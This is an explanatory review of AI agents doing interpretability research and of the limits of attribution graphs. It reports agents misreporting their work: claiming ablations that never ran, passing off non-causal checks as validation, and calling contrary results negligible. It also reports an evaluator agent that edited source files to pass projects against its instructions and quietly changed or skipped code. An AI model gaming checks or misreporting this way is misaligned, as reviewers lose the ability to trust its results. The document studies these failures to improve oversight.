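GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but nearly half of its code calls failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but weaker plans. Khan and colleagues sorted the failed calls by type and found that ordinary programming errors were common with every model. Agents got array dimensions wrong, misused library functions, miscounted positions because of the extra token at the start of the text, or did not store their output under the required name. Better tools could probably prevent many of these errors. They are also easier to notice than an incomplete test, because failed code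 returns an error message, while an incomplete test can appear to confirm the hypothesis.

The ranking of the plans is less certain than the code figures. The human raters agreed only modestly about soundness (κ = 0.37 on this sample), and the totals for Gemini and Claude differ by three points over 17 plans.

Agents built on newer models can still misread a good experiment. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked ten agents to search 131,072 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a given concept. The agents wrote their own test texts and measured how active each candidate was. Claude Opus 5 did read one test correctly. While looking for a "cat" feature, it found that a candidate was more active on "Copycat killer" (44.0) than on sentences about cats (32.9), and rejected it for detecting the letters "cat" rather than the concept.

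The same model then failed on Portuguese, despite an equally good set of controls. It wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, but submitted a feature that scored higher on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). Another agent, built on GLM-5.2, was looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of clinical symptoms. The feature it chose reached 70.25 on a medical history with no symptoms, which the agent treated as negligible in its report. Both agents' own results contradicted their conclusions.

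The best agent in that benchmark scored 31.5 out of 100 when the researchers steered the model with the features the agent had chosen, compared with 57.8 for features that experts had picked. Part of this gap arose because the agents could only measure activations during the search and could not test steering.

### Right answers without a causal test

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without its validation stage, so the first hypothesis went straight into the final explanation. The share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude, but only from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. HyVE achieved most of its score without validation, which may partly explain why Haklay and colleagues' agent did no better than a one-shot baseline on published circuits.

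A comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, makes the point more directly. Khan and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 of the tasks and gave it the same information as HyVE but no fixed procedure. The two systems described the task correctly equally often, about 77% of the time. But Claude Code had intervened on the target model in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from the input-output examples without even loading the model. Someone who compared only the task descriptions would have rated the two systems as equals. (HyVE did do better on tags and component descriptions.)

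Tan, He and colleagues observed a similar difference between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The two models chose the experts' feature about equally often, but Opus repeatedly wrote new texts to test that feature before accepting or rejecting it, while Sonnet often came across it in a search and moved on without testing it.

If no hypothesis for a component passes testing within three attempts, HyVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation and moves on. Yet the standard instructions for the final summary include the sentence "All components have been validated and classified." Unless the summary marks the unresolved components, a reader can't tell that their explanations never passed a test. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to the people who review an agent's work.

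### A circuit published after the training cutoffs

The benchmark's models are small and artificial, so Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers, as in "A + B + C =". According to them, the paper describing this circuit appeared after the reported training cutoffs of the three commercial models, so the agents are unlikely to have remembered it the way Claude remembered the indirect-object circuit. The paper also did not give each component's role, so Khan and colleagues established the roles themselves with interventions on 99 sums that Llama gets right.

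As with entity tracking, an agent could still guess the general mechanism. "This head moves one of the numbers" is a natural guess for any head in the circuit, but guessing which heads are backups, or which components are unnecessary, is harder.

The researchers had deliberately included four components that seem important but are not. The clearest case is the last MLP layer. Of all the MLP layers, it gives the strongest logit-lens signal for the correct sum, but setting it to zero lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Three people then rated the agents' descriptions.

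| Agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the highest score for descriptions on the artificial circuits but did worst here, because it often took a logit lens signal or a token's position as proof that a component mattered. One circuit with ten components is too small a sample to rank the models reliably, but the result shows that a good score on the artificial circuits may not carry over.

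A failed test helped Claude work out the role of head 1 in layer 16. Claude first hypothesised that this head is a main carrier of the third number, C, which predicts that accuracy would drop sharply without it. Removing the head had no effect, so Claude rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when two others are missing, and a second test supported this. In the researchers' own measurements, removing those two heads left accuracy at 41%, and removing this one as well lowered it to 12%. Other components had compensated for the loss of head 1, as feature B did in the toy model, and Claude discovered this only because its first prediction was specific enough for the test to contradict it.

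### Ablations that never ran

MechEvalAgent, a system from Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, looks for a more basic problem, which is a report that doesn't match the work. It makes three kinds of check:

- Coherence: do the conclusions match the recorded results, and did the agent carry out its plan? This also covers effect sizes, the reasons for design choices and statistical uncertainty.
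- Reproducibility: does the code run and compute what it should? A fresh session repeats the work from the plan and code without seeing the report, and another agent compares the two sets of results, allowing a 5% difference.
- Generalisation: does the finding hold for at least one example on a new model and one new input, and does any new method work on a similar task?

In a blog post, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) describe trying an early version of *MechEvalAgent* on three projects: an agent's replication of the indirect-object circuit, a study of how a language model represents sarcasm that an agent had to design itself, and a code repository written by people. The recurring problems they describe include an agent claiming to have run ablation studies when its code showed otherwise, and agents presenting checks that involved no intervention as causal validation.

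Chenhao Tan (2025), in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave an example from an indirect-object study. The agent's "validation" checked whether a component appeared in the list of components supplied at the start. This check could never have refuted the agent's explanation, because it did not run the target model. The report used the right vocabulary and gave no sign of the problem to someone who read nothing else.

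The later paper, *The Story is Not the Science*, covers ten replications by agents, ten open-ended studies by agents and ten repositories written by people. In one replication, the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, although the isolated circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original performance. The researchers suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In a study of unanswerable questions, removing the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. A rerun on the full dataset gave 0.72.

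Human projects had gaps too. For example, one published repository lacked the code for its tests of robustness to attack. But six of the ten human projects passed the check for reporting statistical uncertainty, while none of the 20 agent projects did.

### When the checker is a language model

All three kinds of check rely on Claude Code, which decides whether the plan matches the code, repeats the experiments, compares the outcomes and chooses the new cases. Its judgment affects what it runs and how it interprets the results, but not the numbers that a given piece of code produces.

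The Chicago group found that in early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also played down negative evidence and used ambiguities in the checklist to avoid failing a project. When it had to copy and rerun code exactly, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or changed the copy without saying so. The group mostly solved these problems by restricting the evaluator's access to files and tightening its instructions. The evaluator also missed 20 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found. In one of these, an agent had measured a neuron's effect only on a translation task but reported it as if it held for the full set of tasks.

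The headline failure rates may also be too high. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but a project passes a check only if it passes in all three runs of the evaluator. If the evaluator had an independent 10% chance in each run of wrongly failing a sound project on a given check, the project would have a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of failing that check, and there are about ten such checks. One of them requires code to run without errors, so an agent that fixed its early mistakes but left them in the notebook could be penalized for being transparent.

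The generalisation check has the opposite weakness, because a single successful example is enough to pass. All the failures were in human repositories, often because the code was written for one type of model. For large models, the evaluator sometimes tested only whether early layers had a similar function elsewhere, which the human reviewers considered too weak a test.

Running the code makes the evaluator more reliable. Its agreement with human reviewers fell from above 80% to about 45% on average when it could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. But only one person reviewed each project, and the reviewers were authors of the paper, so their ratings are not an independent test. In his talk, Chenhao Tan said the group did not yet know how to evaluate the evaluator.

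Work that passes every technical check can still support the wrong conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a study outside interpretability in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents completed all the engineering, and the researchers found no misrepresented results in the final papers. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, knowing that agents had written them. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

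### What a checkable trace contains

To check a verdict, a person needs a record of how the agent reached it. Each claim in the explanation should point to a particular run, with the exact code, inputs and raw output. The agent's summary of a run is not enough, because it can be wrong. GLM-5.2, for example, summarised an activation of 70.25 as negligible. HyVE runs each piece of code in a fresh process, so a reviewer can repeat one experiment without recreating everything before it. MechEvalAgent saves its code and output in a notebook, using software from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* calls a notebook tool the most important one its researchers have found for running experiments with agents.

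The record also has to include failed and inconclusive runs. Suppose a weak test passes a wrong hypothesis 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, an agent that can try three hypotheses, all of them wrong, has a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of getting a pass. A reader who sees only the successful run would take it for a single prediction that came true. Failed runs can also make a conclusion more convincing, as with Claude's backup head.

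Finally, the agent should record its prediction before the test, including which result would count against its hypothesis. Otherwise it can describe almost any outcome as support. The prediction also has to differ from what a rival hypothesis predicts, and in the test of the running-fraction head it didn't.

A simple program could check part of this, such as whether any logged run changed the activation of the component named in a claim. It would catch a missing ablation without relying on another language model. Deciding whether a test could distinguish two hypotheses takes judgement, and the modest agreement between Khan and colleagues' raters suggests that people find this hard too.

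Suppose an oracle studies the classifier that flags messages to a landlord as urgent, and reports two claims about the feature labelled "tenant distress".

| | Claim that passes | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the report | "The feature detects repeated exclamation marks, not distress." | "Ablation confirms that the classifier needs this feature." |
| Prediction logged before the test | Active on at least 15 of 20 cheerful messages with "!!", and on at most 5 of 20 distressed messages without it | None |
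| Logged runs | Run 6 stopped with an error because of a miscounted token position. Run 7 used the corrected code and found the feature active on 18 of 20 and 3 of 20. | Run 8 checked that the feature was in the attribution graph. No run set its activation to zero. |
| What a reviewer can conclude | The result supports the claim for messages like these. | The reported experiment is missing, so the claim has no support. |

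The second claim might still be true. Deleting the exclamation marks made the classifier less confident, but the marks also act through the "end of message" feature, so that experiment can't show how much "tenant distress" contributes. The reviewer should ask the oracle to set "tenant distress" to zero, with a prediction logged first, and leave the claim out of the verdict until that result is available.

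## Errors that come from the graph itself

An agent can read every edge of an attribution graph correctly and still be wrong about the target model, because the graph describes a replacement model built for one prompt. The replacement model leaves out part of what the target model computes, and pruning then removes most of what remains.

### Error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues measured how far their transcoders' outputs were from the true MLP outputs. The normalised error averaged about 11.5% for their largest transcoder on the 18-layer research model, and 21.7% for their largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error nodes represent this difference in the graph. They feed into later nodes but have no inputs and no meaningful label, so an agent tracing a path back to one has to stop there.

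Two scores measure how much of a graph this affects. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens. In one example, where the model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

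The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, then 0.8² = 64% of the influence is still traceable after two steps back, and 0.8⁴ = 41% after four. Graphs from per-layer transcoders have longer paths, which probably explains much of their lower score. On another example prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

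Later transcoders have improved these scores slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers, which raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts. But a transcoder that reproduces each layer well may still reproduce the whole model poorly. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders had layer error between that of two neuron-based replacements, but their final predictions were further from the original model's than those of any neuron-based version.

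On some prompts, error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. An agent asked about the refusal would have to explain it using only the remaining features.

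Even where the features account for most of the influence, they may not work the way the target model does. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to an internal value in both the target model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects.

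In a more encouraging test, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. The graphs are therefore a fair guide to which features affect which others, but they poorly predict how large an effect will be many layers later. Both experiments held the target model's attention patterns fixed, so neither result includes the errors that come from leaving attention unexplained.

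### Why attention went where it did

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to the output. These edges are correct, but they don't explain why the model copied that word and not another.

The omission matters more in a multiple-choice question. Haiku answers "B" when asked when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, and the graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the question. A model that always picked the middle option could have a very similar graph, so an agent would have little evidence about whether Haiku used its knowledge of the date.

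Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention from one position to another depends on a score computed from the residual streams at both positions. If features with activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ make up the first residual stream, and features with activations bⱼ and directions uⱼ make up the second, then

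score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + bias and error terms,

where W combines the head's query and key weights. Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features attracts or repels the head's attention. The researchers also recorded how much each head contributes to each edge, so that a reader can look up the relevant heads.

For the multiple-choice question, the researchers found heads that attend to a "correct answer" feature on option B, and they report that steering this feature on the different options supports their account. In the other example, heads on the second "Aunt" attend to names, specifically those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally" for 3–10% of the heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others, which suggests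 that other heads normally compensate.

The method explains individual attention scores, but attention also depends on competition between positions, and a person still has to find the important competitors by hand. Kamath and colleagues tried replacing the attention layers with interpretable features, or adding features for the layers' outputs, but errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs. They instead used sparse autoencoders for the residual stream. With this approach, influence through MLP layers is no longer linear and may be more specific to the prompt.

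Other groups have since published alternatives. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built "complete replacement models" with nodes for attention as well as MLP features, and Neuronpedia can now generate such graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that identifies the signals behind each head's attention without a replacement model. It would be useful to try these methods on the models of Zhong and colleagues, which had hidden rules trained into their attention weights and on which ordinary circuit tracing did not help.

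### One graph, one prompt

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that a graph's error terms are specific to one input. An agent that reads one graph and reports how the model "recalls capitals" has therefore generalised beyond its evidence.

Reading more graphs helps, but combining them is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, because each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts. An agent that matched features across graphs would conclude that the prompts share no mechanism. It would find a shared mechanism if it matched labels instead, but that conclusion would depend on the labels being right.

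Some mechanisms are visible only when researchers compare prompts. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress. These features are inactive on a question about Michael Jordan, so a default graph leaves them out, even though their inactivity is part of why the model answers. The researchers found them by comparing this question with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

### How much to prune

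Pruning requires choosing a cut-off, and that choice has nothing to do with the target model. Ameisen and colleagues show how different cut-offs change the graph for one acronym prompt. Completeness is lower in these pruned graphs than in an unpruned graph because the removed nodes count as errors.

| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
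| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 95% to 80% removes three quarters of the nodes. An agent cannot mention a step that has been cut. This may have happened on the one capitals prompt where Patel and colleagues' pruned graph had no features for the intermediate state or country.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes pruning the same graph in several ways and giving each edge a stability score:

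stability = number of pruned graphs that contain the edge / number of pruned graphs.

The edges with a score of 1 form the consensus graph. On a representative prompt, three settings left graphs with 625, 6,917 and 25,478 edges. Of the edges that appeared in any of these graphs, 625 (2.5%) appeared in all three and 73% appeared in just one. Over 20 short prompts, the consensus graph retained an average of 83% of the full graph's influence.

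The consensus has exactly as many edges as the smallest graph, so the two graphs are identical. With three settings like these, the procedure gives no more information about which edges are robust than the strictest setting alone. A grid of 25 settings is more informative. The strictest setting kept 625 edges, but only 180 survived all 25 settings, so some edges survived heavy pruning and disappeared under lighter pruning. This can happen because pruning removes nodes before it ranks the edges. When more nodes remain, each edge is ranked against more edges.

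### An edge that comes and goes

Suppose an oracle has to decide whether a model works out the state before naming the capital in the Dallas prompt. In this invented graph, the output "Austin" gets 0.60 of its input from "say Austin" and 0.40 directly from "Dallas". "Say Austin" gets 0.75 of its input from "say a capital" and 0.25 from "Texas". "Texas" gets all its input from "Dallas", and "say a capital" gets all its input from "capital".

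An edge's influence is its share of the target node's input multiplied by that node's influence on the output. For the edge from "Texas" to "say Austin", this is 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. Five pruning settings keep the most influential edges until those edges account for at least 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of the total influence. Each setting keeps or removes tied edges together.

| Edge | Influence | Graphs that keep it | Stability |
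|---|---|---|---|
| "say Austin" → "Austin" | 0.60 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| "say a capital" → "say Austin" | 0.45 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| "capital" → "say a capital" | 0.45 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| "Dallas" → "Austin" | 0.40 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| "Texas" → "say Austin" | 0.15 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | 0.15 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |

The four strongest edges account for 1.90 of the total 2.20, or 86%, so the three strictest settings keep only those edges. An oracle that reads one of the resulting graphs finds only the direct edge from "Dallas" and answers "no". An oracle that reads either of the other two graphs finds the route through "Texas" and answers "yes". Each answer is a correct reading of the graph the oracle was given.

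The "Texas" route could still be correct despite its low stability, and the feature swaps on Haiku support a route like it. But a score of 0.4 means the verdict depends on the cut-off, so someone should suppress "Texas" in the target model before accepting either verdict.

Together, unstable edges can also carry a large share of the influence. On Parekh's representative prompt, the consensus edges carried 47% of the influence of all the edges present, and 6,214 less stable edges carried another 45%. A pipeline that gave an agent only the consensus graph would leave out that 45%.

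Parekh also tested whether the consensus graph identifies parts of the target model that matter. Parekh zeroed a random half of the model's internal states, each at one layer and token position, and then restored some of them. Restoring states from the consensus graph raised the logit of the right answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 1.6 for matched states outside it. The consensus states raised the logit more on 17 of 20 prompts.

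When activations from another prompt replaced the zeros, the gains were 7.3 and 0.4. The consensus still had the higher average gain, but it did better on only 13 of 20 prompts, which could easily be chance. The experiment restores whole states, so it cannot confirm any particular edge. It also does not separate the effect of stability from that of influence, because the most stable edges tend to be the most influential.

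All the pruned graphs also come from the same transcoder and the same frozen attention patterns. A mistake in either would appear in every graph, and the affected edges could still have a stability of 1.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested faithfulness, a common score for how well a circuit reproduces the model. Such a score might help researchers choose between graphs or circuits. The circuits in the paper consist of connections between a model's ordinary components instead of transcoder features.

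To compute faithfulness, they keep a circuit's connections intact, replace the signals on all the others, and compare the resulting predictions with the full model's:

faithfulness = −average KL(P_model ‖ P_circuit).

The replacement signals usually come from another prompt. The researchers then measure how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on 100 separate test prompts, except on the greater-than task, where they count valid answers instead. Two circuits of the same size are misranked if the one with higher faithfulness does worse on this test.

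The controlled setup starts from a known circuit and swaps between one component and 75% of the components for others, without using a search algorithm to choose circuits. On four tasks with pretrained language models, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits. On the greater-than task, using zeros as the replacement signals raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuit wrongly ranked higher scored 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

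The researchers then compared circuits that four discovery methods had found on the same four tasks, again with signals from other prompts.

| Discovery method | How it selects connections | Pairs misranked | Average loss when misranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Estimates their effects from gradients | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | Uses integrated gradients, a refinement of the same idea | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
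| ACDC | Tests them by activation patching | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | Learns which ones to keep | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small. One point equals one test prompt in 100, so some of these misrankings may reflect the choice of prompts more than a real difference between the circuits. Serious errors are rarer. In 144 of 15,948 comparisons across all three kinds of replacement signal, faithfulness and two alternative scores all ranked a circuit above one that was better by at least five points.

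Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to the replacement signals, because they give the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. They selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. This reversed the wrong preference in 96 cases, on new prompts as well as those used to find the restoration. The search could try up to 50 restorations per pair, so the result shows that altered inputs can cause misranking, but not that they are the only cause.

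The percentages don't carry over directly to attribution graphs. Test performance also doesn't directly measure mechanism, since two circuits can give the same answers in different ways. But a pipeline that picks the graph with the best score faces a similar risk of picking the wrong one, and an agent would not correct that mistake by explaining the graph carefully.

### Reading the graph and being right about the model

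Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions and gives the answer that the graph supports 95% of the time. Suppose also that the graph's answer is true of the target model 80% of the time, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The agent's verdict is then true in

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%

of cases, including the few where a misreading cancels out an error in the graph. A study that compared the agent with the graph would report 95%. That figure measures how well the agent reads, and the study could not claim that its verdicts about the model are equally accurate. For that, the researchers would need interventions on the target model or models with known answers.

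The intervention should also let attention change, as in Birardi and Paulo's entity swaps. Otherwise it can't reveal an effect that works by redirecting attention.

A pipeline could reduce these errors by using several graphs for each question. Varying the pruning settings takes little extra compute, since the compute-heavy attribution step runs only once, and Parekh has tested this for edges. Graphs from different transcoders would be more independent, but Parekh leaves those to future work. The pipeline could also print the stability score next to each edge in the agent's explanation. Parekh recommends reporting unstable but influential edges as alternative pathways, but did not test whether this helps people or agents reach better verdicts.

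Khan and colleagues' agent described tasks less accurately without its validation stage, which gives some experimental support for intervening before reaching a verdict. That comparison used small models with known circuits, so it doesn't show how often an intervention would catch an error in an attribution graph.

The oracle could also report how much of the influence comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues already use their graph scores to flag prompts where the method works poorly. Given this information for the scrambled malware request, the oracle should answer that the graph does not show what triggered the refusal.
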